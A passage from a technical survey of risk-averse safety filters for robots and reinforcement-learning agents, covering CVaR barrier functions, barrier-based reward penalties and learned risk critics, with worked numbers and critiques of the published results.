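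Samuelson and Yang's own constraint avoids most of this by covering one stage at a time. At each stage, it limits the CVaR of the next state's distance from the safe set, given the information available at that stage. A constraint on the next barrier margin has the same advantage, since the filter re-evaluates it from the current state at each step and the result doesn't have to be consistent with earlier assessments. But this constraint limits the risk of each step, and the risk of the whole run has to be derived from those limits.

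## Putting the risk measure inside the barrier constraint

A safety filter can check the tail of the next barrier margin without any change to the agent, which learns whatever policy its reward favours. Just before the machine acts, the filter works out how bad the next step could be and changes the action only if the tail is too low. In *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions*, Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames (2020) built such a filter around what they call a legacy controller, an existing controller that may be unsafe. The filter doesn't rely on the policy being safe, so the proposed action may come from a neural network, a planner or a person with a joystick. However, the designer must be right about h, the machine's motion and the noise.

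### From one predicted gap to a tail

When the wheels can slip, the filter no longer applies h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now) to a single predicted gap. It requires the CVaR of the barrier margin H to be at least zero:

CVaR_β(h(next) − (1 − γ) h(now)) ≥ 0

The robot has just measured its gap, so (1 − γ) h(now) is a fixed number, and translation invariance lets it move to the other side:

CVaR_β(h(next)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now)

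At β = 1 the left-hand side is the mean of h(next), and as β approaches zero it approaches the worst possible value. With no noise, the condition reduces to the original inequality.

To apply this, the filter needs a model of the slips. Suppose it has a list of 100 equally likely slips and β = 0.05. For a proposed speed, it computes the 100 possible next gaps, averages the five smallest, and compares the result with (1 − γ) times the current gap. If the average is smaller, the filter looks for the speed closest to the proposed one that passes.

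If the slips are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, the filter can instead compute the tail average as the predicted gap minus 0.05κ, where κ is the number of standard deviations set by the chosen risk measure. With the robot 1 m from the wall, steps of 0.1 s and γ = 0.2, the condition is 1 − 0.1v − 0.05κ ≥ 0.8, which gives v ≤ 2 − 0.5κ. For a general gap g, the upper limit on v is 2g − 0.5κ, which reaches zero at g = 0.25κ.

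| What the filter checks (β = 0.05) | Speed limit at 1 m | Gap at which the limit is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 m/s | 0 m |
| VaR | 1.18 m/s | 0.41 m |
| CVaR | 0.97 m/s | 0.52 m |
| EVaR | 0.78 m/s | 0.61 m |
| Worst-case CVaR | −0.18 m/s | 1.09 m |

The negative limit means the robot must back up when it is one metre from a wall. A robot that cannot reverse would have no permitted action there, so the filter could not return one.

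Part of this severity comes from the noise model, which gives even a parked robot a random jump of about 5 cm per step. Real wheel slip shrinks as the robot slows. If the standard deviation were 0.025v metres, the same 5 cm at 2 m/s, the speed limit at one metre would be 0.2/(0.1 + 0.025κ), or 1.32 m/s for CVaR and 0.96 m/s for worst-case CVaR. Standing still would always be permitted.

### What a CVaR barrier function guarantees

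Ahmadi and colleagues call h a CVaR barrier function if the condition above holds at every state for some constant decay rate. Their theorem covers a system that starts in the safe set. At every later step t,

CVaR_β(CVaR_β(… h(x_t) …)) ≥ (1 − γ)ᵗ h(x₀) ≥ 0

where CVaR appears t times, once for each step. This is the nested form of risk, which avoids time inconsistency.

The proof applies the condition one step at a time. Conditional on x₁, the CVaR of h(x₂) is at least (1 − γ) h(x₁). Taking the CVaR of both sides conditional on x₀ preserves the inequality, because CVaR is monotone. Because CVaR is also positively homogeneous, the right-hand side becomes (1 − γ) CVaR_β(h(x₁)), which is at least (1 − γ)² h(x₀) by the condition at the first step. Repeating the argument gives the result for any t. The proof doesn't use subadditivity, so it also works for VaR, which isn't coherent.

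The guaranteed number is hard to interpret. Suppose the robot starts at 1 m and always moves at the CVaR limit from the table, reversing when the limit is negative. After ten steps, the nested CVaR of its gap is 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11 m, while its average gap is 0.57 m, with a standard deviation of 0.08 m. The 0.11 m comes from taking the bad tail at each of the ten steps, so it is far below the robot's usual gap. It also isn't the probability of contact during the run, which needs a separate argument.

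The theorem assumes a finite list of possible disturbances with known probabilities. Those probabilities must not change over time or depend on the state, the action or earlier disturbances. As with any CBF, every state must have an allowed action that satisfies the condition.

Anyone implementing the method also needs to correct the CVaR formula printed by Ahmadi and colleagues, which averages the highest values of h instead of the lowest. Because their optimisation problem leaves the auxiliary variable ζ free, a large enough ζ satisfies the printed constraint for any action. *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty* (Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames, 2022) gives the lower-tail version. If the motion and h are both linear, that version turns the constraint into a set of linear inequalities, so the filter is an ordinary quadratic program and does not need the 2020 paper's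 difference-convex programming.

### The walking robot

Ahmadi and colleagues tested their filter in a detailed simulation of Cassie, a two-legged robot, without a reinforcement learning agent. The filter adjusted the step sizes chosen by the legacy controller, a model predictive controller, which uses a model to plan ahead. The disturbance was the difference between a simplified linear model of walking and the simulated robot's actual motion. The team used several hours of simulated walking to find a region containing these differences, then drew random samples from it and treated them as equally likely.

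In the first case, the controller walked the robot straight towards a wall that the controller did not know about. Without a filter, the robot hit the wall. With β = 0.999, which makes the risk measure practically the mean, the robot stopped at the wall and the disturbance carried it over the boundary. With β = 0.1, it stayed clear. This suggests that the code used the correct tail, since constraining the upper tail would have let the robot come closer than constraining the mean did.

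The failure at β = 0.999 is expected from the running example. If a robot drives at the mean-based limit, its average gap shrinks towards zero, so in the long run random slips put it past the boundary about half the time. *Risk-Averse Control via CVaR Barrier Functions* (2021), the journal version of the same work, argues that safety in the mean is reasonable only when the concern is behaviour over many runs.

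The other two cases used β = 0.5. In one, the wall slanted, and the robot kept walking forward while stepping sideways to keep its distance. In the other, the robot followed a winding path between two walls without a collision. For several obstacles, the paper applies CVaR to the smallest of the h values. This is stricter than checking each obstacle separately, because the same worst share β includes slips towards either wall.

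The theorem does not strictly cover these simulations. The equal probabilities were an assumption, and the model's error depends on the robot's full state and motor torques, but the theorem requires disturbances that don't depend on them. The paper shows individual trajectories in which the filter behaves as intended, but it doesn't count collisions over many runs, so how often the filter fails is unknown.

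### Nonlinear systems and recovery

Singletary and colleagues extend the method to any coherent risk measure and replace the factor 1 − γ with a convex increasing function. The assumptions about the disturbances are the same, and the guarantee has the same form, with the chosen measure nested once per step.

They also treat a system that starts outside the safe set. With ρ as the risk measure and ε as a small positive target, the stronger condition is

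ρ(h(next)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now) + γε

At each step the system must close at least a fraction γ of its distance to ε, as measured by ρ. After t steps, the nested risk is at least ε − (1 − γ)ᵗ(ε − h₀), where h₀ is the negative starting value. Setting this bound to zero shows that the nested risk becomes nonnegative after at most ln((ε − h₀)/ε) / ln(1/(1 − γ)) steps, rounded up.

The test used a simulated cart with a pole hinged to it, and again no reinforcement learning agent. The cart had to stay on one side of a line at position zero. Random disturbances had standard deviations of 0.05 for the cart's position and the pole's angle, and 0.2 for their velocities. For a cart approaching the line, h was positive if the cart could still brake in time at an assumed maximum deceleration. But h could also be positive for a cart already past the line if it was returning fast enough, so h ≥ 0 did not guarantee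 that the cart was on the correct side.

When the filter checked only the mean, the cart frequently violated the limit. With CVaR at β = 0.01, the cart stayed safe for the whole plotted run. Each decision took about 0.7 milliseconds on a laptop even though the problem was nonlinear, so the method may be quick enough to control fast machines.

For the recovery test, the cart started at h₀ = −0.2 with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95 (the paper lists γ as 0.05 because it uses the symbol for the fraction kept rather than the fraction used up). The formula gives 0.37, which the paper reports in seconds, but the theorem's bound is in steps, so the bound is a single step. The simulated cart had recovered after 0.08 seconds.

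### When the state or the noise is uncertain

These two methods assume that the safety filter knows the current state and the probabilities of the disturbances. *Risk-Aware Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* needs neither, but it applies only to linear systems with a known model and known noise covariances. A Kalman filter estimates the state's mean and covariance, and the safety filter uses these estimates to compute the worst-case CVaR of H.

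Since h(now) is also uncertain here, it has to stay inside the risk measure. The same unknown position affects both sides of the inequality, which reduces the effect of this uncertainty. In the running example, H = 0.2 × gap − 0.1v + slip, so a 10 cm error in measuring the gap moves H by only 2 cm. Combined with slips of 5 cm, this error raises the standard deviation of H to 5.4 cm. At an estimated gap of one metre, the CVaR limit falls from 0.97 to 0.89 m/s, and the worst-case limit from −0.18 to −0.35 m/s.

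The paper proves that when the boundary of the safe set is flat, the risk condition is equivalent to one linear inequality in the input. The action shifts the mean of H but not its spread, so the filter can compute the risk term before choosing the action. For an ellipsoidal safe set, the paper gives only a sufficient condition, so the filter may reject some actions that satisfy the original constraint. The paper derives this condition by using subadditivity to split the risk into terms and bounding each one. Both theorems show how to check the constraint at one step, but neither establishes how long the system will remain safe.

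The simulated test used a vehicle with a sensor that measured its position but not its velocity. A fixed formula steered it towards the origin, with no reinforcement learning agent. The risk level β and the decay rate were both 0.3. The vehicle spent most of its trajectory in the unsafe region when the constraint used only the expected value. With worst-case CVaR, it stayed in the safe region and still approached the origin. However, β = 0.3 corresponds to a κ of only 1.53, which is less than the value required for VaR at 5% under Gaussian noise. At β = 0.05 the margin would be almost three times as large, and the test does not show whether the vehicle could still reach its goal.

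Liao and Yang instead learn the noise covariance while the vehicle drives. They want to limit a truck's sideslip, the angle between where it points and where it moves, without estimating how slippery the road is. Their h is positive while sideslip stays below a limit that depends on the load, nominally 8.6°. They constrain the rate of change of h by requiring CVaR_β(ḣ + α(h)) ≥ 0.

Every 50 milliseconds a simple vehicle model predicts the truck's next sideslip, turning rate and sideways acceleration, and the controller uses the prediction errors to update the covariance. Older errors lose 1% of their weight at each step, so the estimate mostly reflects the last five seconds. If the road changes and the predictions get worse, the estimated noise grows and the filter keeps a larger margin.

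The per-step bound of about 2% requires Gaussian noise and a learned covariance at least as large as the true one. It also requires the controller to satisfy the constraint fully, but the optimisation problem includes a slack variable that lets the controller break the constraint for a penalty. The published problem also adds the term κσ where the derivation subtracts it, a sign error that would allow riskier actions as noise grows. With the correct sign, the constraint requires a linear function to exceed a norm. This is a standard convex constraint that solvers can handle directly, although the paper calls it non-convex and solves it by repeated approximation.

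Liao and Yang simulated a six-wheeled, 45-tonne mining truck in a double lane change at up to 54 km/h on a surface with irregular grip, and on a winding path at up to 72 km/h on a slippery road. A conventional path-tracking controller proposed the actions, so this test had no reinforcement learning agent either.

| | Lane change: peak sideslip | Path error | Filter active | Winding path: peak sideslip | Path error | Filter active |
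|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 64.0° | 29.7 m | 0% | 39.8° | 58.1 m | 0% |
| Plain barrier | 20.5° | 2.3 m | 45% | 3.8° | 1.6 m | 60% |
| Worst-case barrier | 18.2° | 19.4 m | 52% | 3.8° | 0.9 m | 86% |
| CVaR barrier with learned noise | 1.1° | 1.1 m | 52% | 2.2° | 1.2 m | 71% |

In the lane change, only the CVaR controller stayed within the sideslip limit. On the winding path, the paper's table shows that all three barriers stayed within the limit and that the worst-case barrier followed the path more closely than the CVaR barrier. But the paper's text reports that the plain barrier lost control on this path, with sideslip above 12°. This contradiction makes the winding-path comparison hard to rely on.

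In the same simulations, learning the noise covariance appeared to matter more than measuring tail risk with CVaR. On the winding path, removing CVaR raised the path error from 1.2 to 1.9 m and the peak sideslip from 2.15° to 2.41°. Keeping CVaR but fixing the covariance at its initial value raised the path error to 87 m. The filter was then active at every step, and the truck drove nearly straight instead of following the curves. Liao and Yang attribute this to an initial covariance that was too small. A covariance that was too small would have loosened the constraint, so one that was too large is a better explanation.

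### An agent that keeps being overruled

The main objection to this design is about learning, and none of the four tests involved a controller that learns. Suppose an agent one metre from the wall proposes a speed between 1 and 3 m/s. The CVaR filter reduces any such proposal to 0.97 m/s, so the next gap and the reward have the same distribution each time, and the agent can't learn which of these speeds is safer. If it credits the result to its own proposal, 3 m/s looks as good as 0.97 m/s, and it has no reason to propose a lower speed. If someone later removes the filter, the agent may well drive at 3 m/s.

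The fixed controllers at least show how often a filter may have to intervene. Cassie's controller kept directing the robot forward while the filter held it back. The truck's filter was active in 52% of steps in one scenario and 71% in the other.

Separating the safety layer from the policy makes the layer checkable. The theorems hold for any sequence of actions that satisfies the constraint, whatever policy proposed them. An engineer can therefore examine h, the motion model, the noise model and the solver without analysing a neural network, and does not have to repeat the work whenever the agent is retrained.

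This is a good argument for a separate filter, but it depends on the noise model remaining valid for every policy. Cassie's list of disturbances came from particular walking behaviours. A new policy that walks differently could produce model errors outside that list, and the filter would underestimate the risk. The argument also requires a permitted action at every state. *Risk-Aware Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* suggests relaxing the constraint when no such action exists, much as Liao and Yang do, but the original guarantee does not cover those steps.

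Even a perfectly checked filter does not make the agent good at its task. The filter returns the permitted action nearest to the one the agent proposed, and that action may be a poor choice for reaching the goal. In Cassie's first case, the filter kept the robot away from the wall but did not guide it round, which would have required a controller that had information about the wall.

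## Putting the risk signal into the reward and the critics

A filter keeps an agent from learning which of its proposals are unsafe, so many researchers put the risk signal into the learning process. They expect that an agent penalized for risky actions during training will rarely propose them afterwards. A filter would then have little to correct, and the machine might run without one.

To account for risk in the reward or the critics, designers commonly train a separate critic on a risk signal and limit its average prediction, add a penalty to the reward whenever an action breaks the barrier inequality, or train the agent to maximise the CVaR of its return instead of the mean.

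### A critic for risk

The parallel method of Wen and colleagues is an early example from automated driving. To the usual actor and critic they added a safety critic, the risk network, and called the result an Actor-Critic-Risk architecture. The risk network predicts the discounted sum of future risk signals, Q_risk(s, a). Each new policy π must then satisfy

E[(π(a|s) / π_old(a|s)) · Q_risk(s, a)] ≤ d

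The expectation covers states and actions that the old policy produced, and the ratio gives more weight to actions that the new policy would choose more often. This lets the agent estimate the risk of an update before trying it. Suppose the old policy brakes near a wall half the time and rushes half the time, and the risk network predicts 0.01 for braking and 0.2 for rushing. The average risk is 0.105. If a new policy would brake nine times in ten, the ratios are 1.8 for braking and 0.2 for rushing, and the same data give an average of 0.029.

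This estimate ignores the fact that a new policy also reaches new states, so it is reliable only for small changes. Wen and colleagues therefore limit how far the action probabilities may move in one update, a limit known as a trust region. Sometimes no update within the trust region brings the risk under the budget. (The paper's test for this is the wrong way round, and labels the unsolvable case as feasible.)

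When the constrained policy update has no solution, *Constrained Policy Optimization* takes a recovery step that reduces risk and ignores the return. Wen and colleagues, whose method builds on it, object that the policy may be sound and the car may just be in a dangerous place, in which case recovery steps slow learning. They run several learners in parallel with one shared policy. Only learners whose problem is solvable contribute data to the policy update, and the recovery step is used only when no learner has a solvable problem. Data from the other learners still train the value and risk networks. One drawback is that the most dangerous situations then affect the policy only indirectly, through those networks.

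Wen and colleagues tested the method in simulations of lane keeping and intersection crossing, and describe it as approximately rather than strictly safe. Like other methods that limit an average, it does not control rare, extreme outcomes.

### A penalty for breaking the barrier inequality

A barrier can supply a penalty long before any contact occurs. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, compute one from the action that the policy proposes:

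r_CBF = min(ḣ(x, u_proposed) + αh(x), 0) + exp(−‖u_proposed − u_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

Here u_safe is the action that a safety filter would return, α is a constant, and σ sets how quickly the second part grows. The first part is zero if the proposed action satisfies the barrier inequality, and otherwise it is the negative of the violation amount. The second part, the exponential minus one, is zero if the filter would leave the action unchanged and approaches −1 for large corrections.

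For the robot one metre from the wall with α = 2 per second, the speed limit is 2 m/s. With σ = 0.5 m/s, a proposal of 3 m/s receives −1 from the first part and −0.98 from the second. A proposal of 1.5 m/s receives no penalty.

Yang and colleagues add this penalty to the task reward and also run the filter during training, so the simulated robot carries out u_safe. They remove the filter when they deploy the policy.

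Combining the filter with a penalty has an advantage over using a penalty alone. If the filter limits speed to 2 m/s, proposals of 3 m/s and 2 m/s earn the same task reward, but only the first incurs the penalty, so even a small penalty makes the unsafe proposal the worse choice. Without the filter, the robot would actually travel at 3 m/s, and the time saved could outweigh the penalty. This argument applies to the best possible policy, though, and a trained network may fall short of it, especially in states that were rare in training.

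The theory in *CBF-RL* concerns the filter. To avoid calling a solver during training, Yang and colleagues use the one-line solution for a single constraint. That solution comes from the continuous-time inequality, but the simulator moves in steps of length Δt. They prove that, for a point that moves exactly as commanded,

h(after k steps) ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h(start) − μ/(αΔt)

where μ is the largest error that the filter makes in one step by treating h as a straight line. Each step can add an error of up to μ, and earlier errors shrink by the factor 1 − αΔt, so the total never exceeds μ/(αΔt). With αΔt = 0.01, the total could reach a hundred times the one-step error. However, μ shrinks faster than Δt, so with short enough steps the bound approaches the usual one. For a flat wall, μ is zero.

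The theorem requires the filter to be running, so it does not cover the policy after deployment. It also assumes that h is smooth. In the paper's navigation task, h is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, so it is not smooth where two of them are tied for nearest.

### What remains after the filter is gone

Yang and colleagues tested the parts of their method on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, with random positions in each run. They trained four policies and tested them in 1,000 new environments.

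| Training | Filter at deployment | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier penalty | Yes | 99.0% |
| Filter and barrier penalty | No | 92.7% |
| Barrier penalty only | No | 91.9% |
| Filter only | Yes | 98.8% |
| Filter only | No | 38.7% |
| Neither | No | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than the policy trained without one. This would be expected if the filter hides the consequences of unsafe actions the policy proposes.

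Most of the benefit at deployment came from the penalty. Without a filter at deployment, the combined method beat the penalty alone by 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the sampling error for 1,000 environments. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, with a standard deviation of 20% of its top speed, the gap widened: the combined method succeeded in 91.7% of environments and the penalty alone in 87.6%. The paper gives one success rate per method, so it is unclear how much of this gap would remain if the researchers repeated the training. During training, filtering prevented violations and sped up convergence.

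Removing the filter from the combined policy raised its failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. If the filter can stay in place, the table gives little reason to add the penalty, since the policy trained with only a filter succeeded almost as often as the combined policy.

The comparison with the policy that had neither part is less informative, because that policy was trained with little incentive to avoid obstacles. A collision subtracted 1 point from its reward, while a single step towards the goal could add as many as 20.

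The researchers then applied the method to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They trained the policies in simulation and transferred them to the robot without further training. For obstacle avoidance, h was the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle, which they modelled as a cylinder. For stairs, h was the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, because the robot can trip if its toe hits the riser.

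On an obstacle course, the robot used a depth camera to locate obstacles and avoided them even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It then climbed 14 cm steps using only its sense of its own joints and motion. It also climbed 30 cm steps indoors and two kinds of concrete stairs outdoors. With a policy trained without the barrier changes, the robot caught its feet on the 30 cm steps and stumbled.

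These tests show that a policy trained this way can work on real hardware. The paper shows example runs but does not count successes over many attempts, so it gives no failure rate. Stair training also used a modified reward for lifting the feet and a penalty on the force of the swinging foot, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the barrier.

### Clipped penalties for cars at an intersection

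Filtering becomes harder when many vehicles share a road, because the constraints make each car's safe actions depend on what the other cars do. Xu and Alrifaee (2026) use barrier penalties for this reason in *Beyond Safety Filtering*. They simulated small automated cars, with a top speed of 1 m/s, crossing a multi-lane four-way intersection. Each car had one barrier for each edge of its road and one for each of the other cars.

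A car controls its acceleration and steering rate, which do not change its distance from an obstacle immediately. Xu and Alrifaee therefore expand h to second order over one time step, which gives a barrier value ψ that depends on the chosen action. For a pair of cars, they compute ψ from the actions that both cars actually chose. They then convert it into a penalty:

penalty = −min(max(−ψ/ψ_max, 0), 1)

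The penalty is zero when the action satisfies the constraint. Otherwise it falls in proportion to the violation, reaching −1 at ψ_max and staying there for larger violations. For the robot at the wall, ψ equals the barrier margin H. The table compares the two penalties for that robot at one metre, with σ = 0.5 m/s and ψ_max = 0.1 m.

| Proposed speed | Barrier margin H | Penalty of Yang and colleagues | Penalty of Xu and Alrifaee |
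|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.05 m | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 m/s | −0.05 m | −1.13 | −0.5 |
| 3 m/s | −0.10 m | −1.98 | −1 |
| 6 m/s | −0.40 m | −5.00 | −1 |

Clipping stops a single severe violation from dominating the reward. But it also penalizes 6 m/s no more than 3 m/s, so it discards information about severity for the worst violations, where that information matters most.

Xu and Alrifaee compared their method with two other penalties, one based on distance and one based on time to collision, the time until two cars would meet if both kept their current velocity. Despite the paper's title, they did not test their method against a running filter. They scored each policy over 60 seconds, adding one point for each car that reached its exit and subtracting one for each collision and a small amount for uncomfortable driving. They repeated this for a range of penalty settings.

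| Penalty based on | Mean score over settings | Standard deviation over settings | Best score | Filter correction at the best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The last column shows how much a barrier filter would have changed the policy's actions. Xu and Alrifaee calculated the correction at each step but let the cars take their original actions. The low figure for the barrier penalty supports the claim that policies trained with it need little correction. However, the penalty based on time to collision performed almost as well when well tuned, with a correction of 1.9% and a best score only 0.8 points lower.

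The barrier penalty's main advantage in this experiment was that it was easier to tune. It had one threshold to set instead of two, and every threshold the researchers tried gave a positive score. However, the averages depend on which settings they tried for each method.

The score also combines exits and collisions, so the results do not show how often the cars collided. With a comfort penalty of 0.5, nine exits with no collisions would score 8.5, and so would fifteen exits with six collisions.

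### CVaR for losses and a barrier for limits

A hedging agent trades to offset the risk of an existing portfolio. It can suffer a large loss in a rare market move even if every trade follows the rules, and it can break a rule, such as a cap on borrowing, even in a calm market. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) uses CVaR for the losses and a CBF-QP for the rules.

The learning part replaces the expected return with a tail average. Its critic predicts quantiles of the total return Z, and training tries to maximise

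CVaR_β(Z) ≈ the average of the predicted quantiles Q(x, u; τ) over the sampled levels τ ≤ β

where τ is the level of the quantile. The paper's integral for this quantity averages the lowest losses, which are the best outcomes, but the sample formula next to it correctly uses the lowest returns.

Training starts at β = 0.10 and tightens to 0.025. At 0.025, only one in forty uniformly drawn quantile levels falls in the tail, so the tail average is noisy. Zhang's method therefore samples low quantiles more often and reweights them to compensate.

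The method judges individual trades by adding the loss from one step to the CVaR predicted for the next state. This sum is an approximation because CVaR, unlike an average, does not obey the tower rule. The agent therefore does not strictly minimise the CVaR of its total loss.

The CBF-QP then checks each proposed trade. Each rule has its own barrier, such as the maximum permitted leverage minus the current leverage. The program also limits the size of trades and how quickly they change, and keeps the portfolio's exposure within a band around its target. It returns the trade closest to the proposed one, after an adjustment for trading costs. It records which constraints forced a change, so a risk manager can see, for example, that the leverage cap reduced a particular trade. A CVaR objective alone would not provide this record.

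The two parts still interact because the filter runs during training, so the agent learns from trades the filter has already changed. The agent also receives a penalty whenever the program has to relax a barrier constraint or the solver fails. Because the same filter stays in place at deployment, the policy doesn't face the sudden change that reduced the success rate of the filter-only policy in *CBF-RL* to 38.7%.

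Zhang tested the method in simulated markets for the S&P 500 index and the VIX, an index of expected volatility. Compared with a baseline that used only the quadratic program, the method improved the worst 1–3% of outcomes and left the middle of the distribution similar. When Zhang removed the CVaR objective but kept the filter, the agent stayed within the hard limits but did not consistently reduce its worst losses. This supports using the filter to enforce hard limits and the CVaR objective to reduce tail losses. However, removing some of the filter's guards led to larger losses near the options' expiry, so the filter also affected tail losses.

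The evidence is limited because Zhang reports only the direction of change in these comparisons, without effect sizes, and all the markets were synthetic. The paper also reports no violations of hard constraints whenever the program could be solved without relaxing them, but this follows almost directly from the fact that a solution must satisfy the constraints.

### When the reward outweighs the penalty

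A penalty discourages unsafe actions but does not rule them out. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) calls policies trained this way "safety-informed" rather than safe, because other goals can override the penalty.

The reward that Xu and Alrifaee use shows how this could happen. A car earns up to 0.1 points per step for moving forward. Its safety penalty is the average of three parts, one for each road edge and one for the other cars. The part for the other cars is an average over all of them. With N cars, the largest penalty for endangering one other car is therefore 1/(3(N − 1)). With five cars that is 0.083, less than the car can earn by driving at full speed. The penalty for the same dangerous manoeuvre also shrinks as the intersection gets busier.

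Raising the penalty helps but does not remove the problem. In the navigation task of Yang and colleagues, exceeding the barrier's limit by one unit of speed reduces the reward by about 198 points per step, while progress adds at most 20. The penalty should easily outweigh the gain from progress, yet the policy trained on it alone still failed in 8.1% of environments. Even with a suitable reward, the network has to learn the right action for every situation it encounters.

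Kim tested barrier penalties in a simulation of a robot moving through a crowd. Kim trained two policies with the same procedure. The base policy used the reward design of an earlier crowd-navigation system, and the other added a barrier reward based on the work of Yang and colleagues. Kim ran each policy directly and through the same CBF-QP, which gave four conditions. The control input was the robot's velocity, which could change every 0.1 seconds, and 10 to 20 obstacles moved around the robot. Each condition ran for 500 new episodes at each crowd size.

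All four conditions got worse as the crowd grew. With 20 obstacles, the results were:

| Policy | Filter | Success rate | Collision rate | Collisions in 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No | 80.6% | 19.4% | 97 |
| Barrier reward | No | 84.4% | 15.6% | 78 |
| Base | Yes | 89.2% | 10.8% | 54 |
| Barrier reward | Yes | 90.2% | 9.8% | 49 |

Adding the filter to the base policy prevented 43 collisions, compared with 19 for the barrier reward. The collision rates of the two unfiltered policies differed by 3.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance, since the standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points if the episodes were independent. The filter's effect on the base policy, 8.6 points, is much clearer. With the filter in place, the barrier reward made a difference of only five collisions.

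The filter did not prevent every collision either. Kim attributes this to conflicts that can arise between several constraints when the robot has a limited top speed, and to errors that arise because the filter acts only at intervals.

Kim's study tests only part of *CBF-RL*. Kim describes adding a barrier reward but does not mention filtering actions during training, so the second policy most resembles the penalty-only policy of Yang and colleagues. That policy improved far more over its baseline, from 51.4% to 91.9%, but its obstacles stood still and its baseline was weaker. Either difference could explain its larger improvement. In both studies, the policy trained with a barrier reward failed less often with a filter than without one.

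A user may still reasonably prefer a policy that behaves well in tests to one with a formal guarantee. Many users accept a small failure rate if they know what it is, and tests can estimate it, although Kim points out that a system can succeed in a million trials and fail in the next one. If a robot completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, provided that later conditions resemble the test. With 100 trials, the limit is about 3%. According to Kim, robot demonstrations often rely on only 10 to 100 trials, too few to support a claim of high reliability.

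A runtime filter can also be impractical. Yang and colleagues note that noisy estimates of a real robot's state make filters difficult to deploy. On stairs, their humanoid had no sensor that located the next riser, so it could not have calculated the barrier value that a filter needs. The simulator provided each riser's position, so they could use the barrier in training. For such a robot, a barrier penalty may be the only practical way to use the barrier. Kim's robot did have a working filter, and its barrier-trained policy had 78 collisions without the filter, compared with 49 with it.

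## Using a learned risk estimate as the barrier

Every barrier so far has been a function written by an engineer, such as the gap to a wall or the distance from a foot to the next stair. A legged robot may stumble and fall half a second later, and nobody has a formula for its distance to a fall. Even for avoiding a wall, the gap alone is not a valid barrier if the robot's brakes are too weak to stop it in time.

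Some researchers therefore learn h instead. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can train a safety critic, whose output rises before a failure. In their view, the critic needs little more than a threshold to serve as a barrier.

### From predicted cost to a barrier

The construction starts with a cost c(x) that is never negative and is at least some positive number ĉ in every unsafe state. A backup policy learns to keep this cost as low as possible and has no other goal. Its value function is

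V(x) = E[c(x₀) + ρc(x₁) + ρ²c(x₂) + …], starting from x₀ = x

where ρ is the discount factor. The first term is the cost of the current state and the later terms cannot be negative, so V is at least ĉ in every unsafe state. Any state with V below ĉ is therefore safe. A higher threshold often works too, and the designer may use any level L that V exceeds in every unsafe state. The barrier is then

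h(x) = L − V(x)

and the set where h ≥ 0 lies inside the safe set. To stay in it, the agent must choose actions for which V(next) ≤ L, which is the same as h(next) ≥ 0. This is the discrete barrier inequality with γ = 1. A smaller γ matters less here than it did for the gap, because V already looks ahead.

Suppose the cost is 1 for each step in contact with the wall, a robot that hits the wall stays against it, and ρ = 0.9. A robot in contact with the wall has V = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A robot that can no longer stop and will hit the wall in k steps has V = 10 × 0.9ᵏ. If full braking from top speed takes at most ten steps, V is at least about 3.5 for every robot that can't stop in time and 0 for every robot that can. With L = 3, the set contains exactly the states from which the robot can stop in time, without the designer having to calculate a braking distance.

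The level L still has to be chosen carefully, because a level set is useful as a barrier only if, from every state in it, some action keeps the system inside. With L = 9.5, the set would exclude every state in which the robot touches the wall but include states in which it is one step from a collision it can't avoid.

### The exponential risk condition

Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the construction to systems with noise and uncertain dynamics. Psychologists use "inhibitory control" for the ability to suppress a habitual response, which in this case is the action that the reward-seeking policy proposes. The level set comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, which guarded against the worst plausible dynamics and so led to a difficult min-max problem. Lederer and colleagues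 use entropic risk instead, the exponential measure whose parameter θ sets how heavily bad outcomes count. Written for h, their condition is

Ent_θ(h(next)) ≥ m, with m > 0

(They write it for V and call the parameter β, although a larger value means more caution.)

The Chernoff inequality then bounds the probability of leaving the set:

P(h(next) < 0) ≤ E[e^(−θh(next))] = e^(−θ Ent_θ(h(next))) ≤ e^(−θm)

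With θm = 3, the chance of leaving the set in one step is at most 5%.

Many pairs of θ and m give the same bound, but some are far more conservative than others. If h(next) is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, a 5% bound requires its mean to be at least 3.1 with θ = 1, 1.2 with θ = 5, and 2.7 with θ = 20. If θ is too large, no action satisfies the condition, a failure control theorists call neurotic breakdown.

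The 2025 journal version, *Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lederer, Noorani and colleagues), proposes a filter that chooses θ and m at each step to reach a target failure probability δ. Whenever the filter reaches the target, its condition amounts to EVaR_δ(h(next)) ≥ 0, since EVaR is defined by the same search over θ. The paper also adds a test for rejecting a policy, using a negative θ to give the most weight to good outcomes. If the next value at some state is well above L even under this optimistic measure, the policy will probably leave the set from there. Some policies neither meet the filter's condition nor fail the rejection test, so they remain undecided.

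### A backup policy that keeps the filter feasible

The method trains two policies. The task policy learns from the usual reward, and the backup policy learns to minimise V by reinforcement learning with no risk measure in its objective. At run time, the filter returns the action closest to the task policy's proposal that satisfies the risk condition. To predict the next state, the filter needs a probability distribution over possible models of the machine, from which it draws samples. The risk measure therefore accounts for uncertainty about the dynamics as well as noise.

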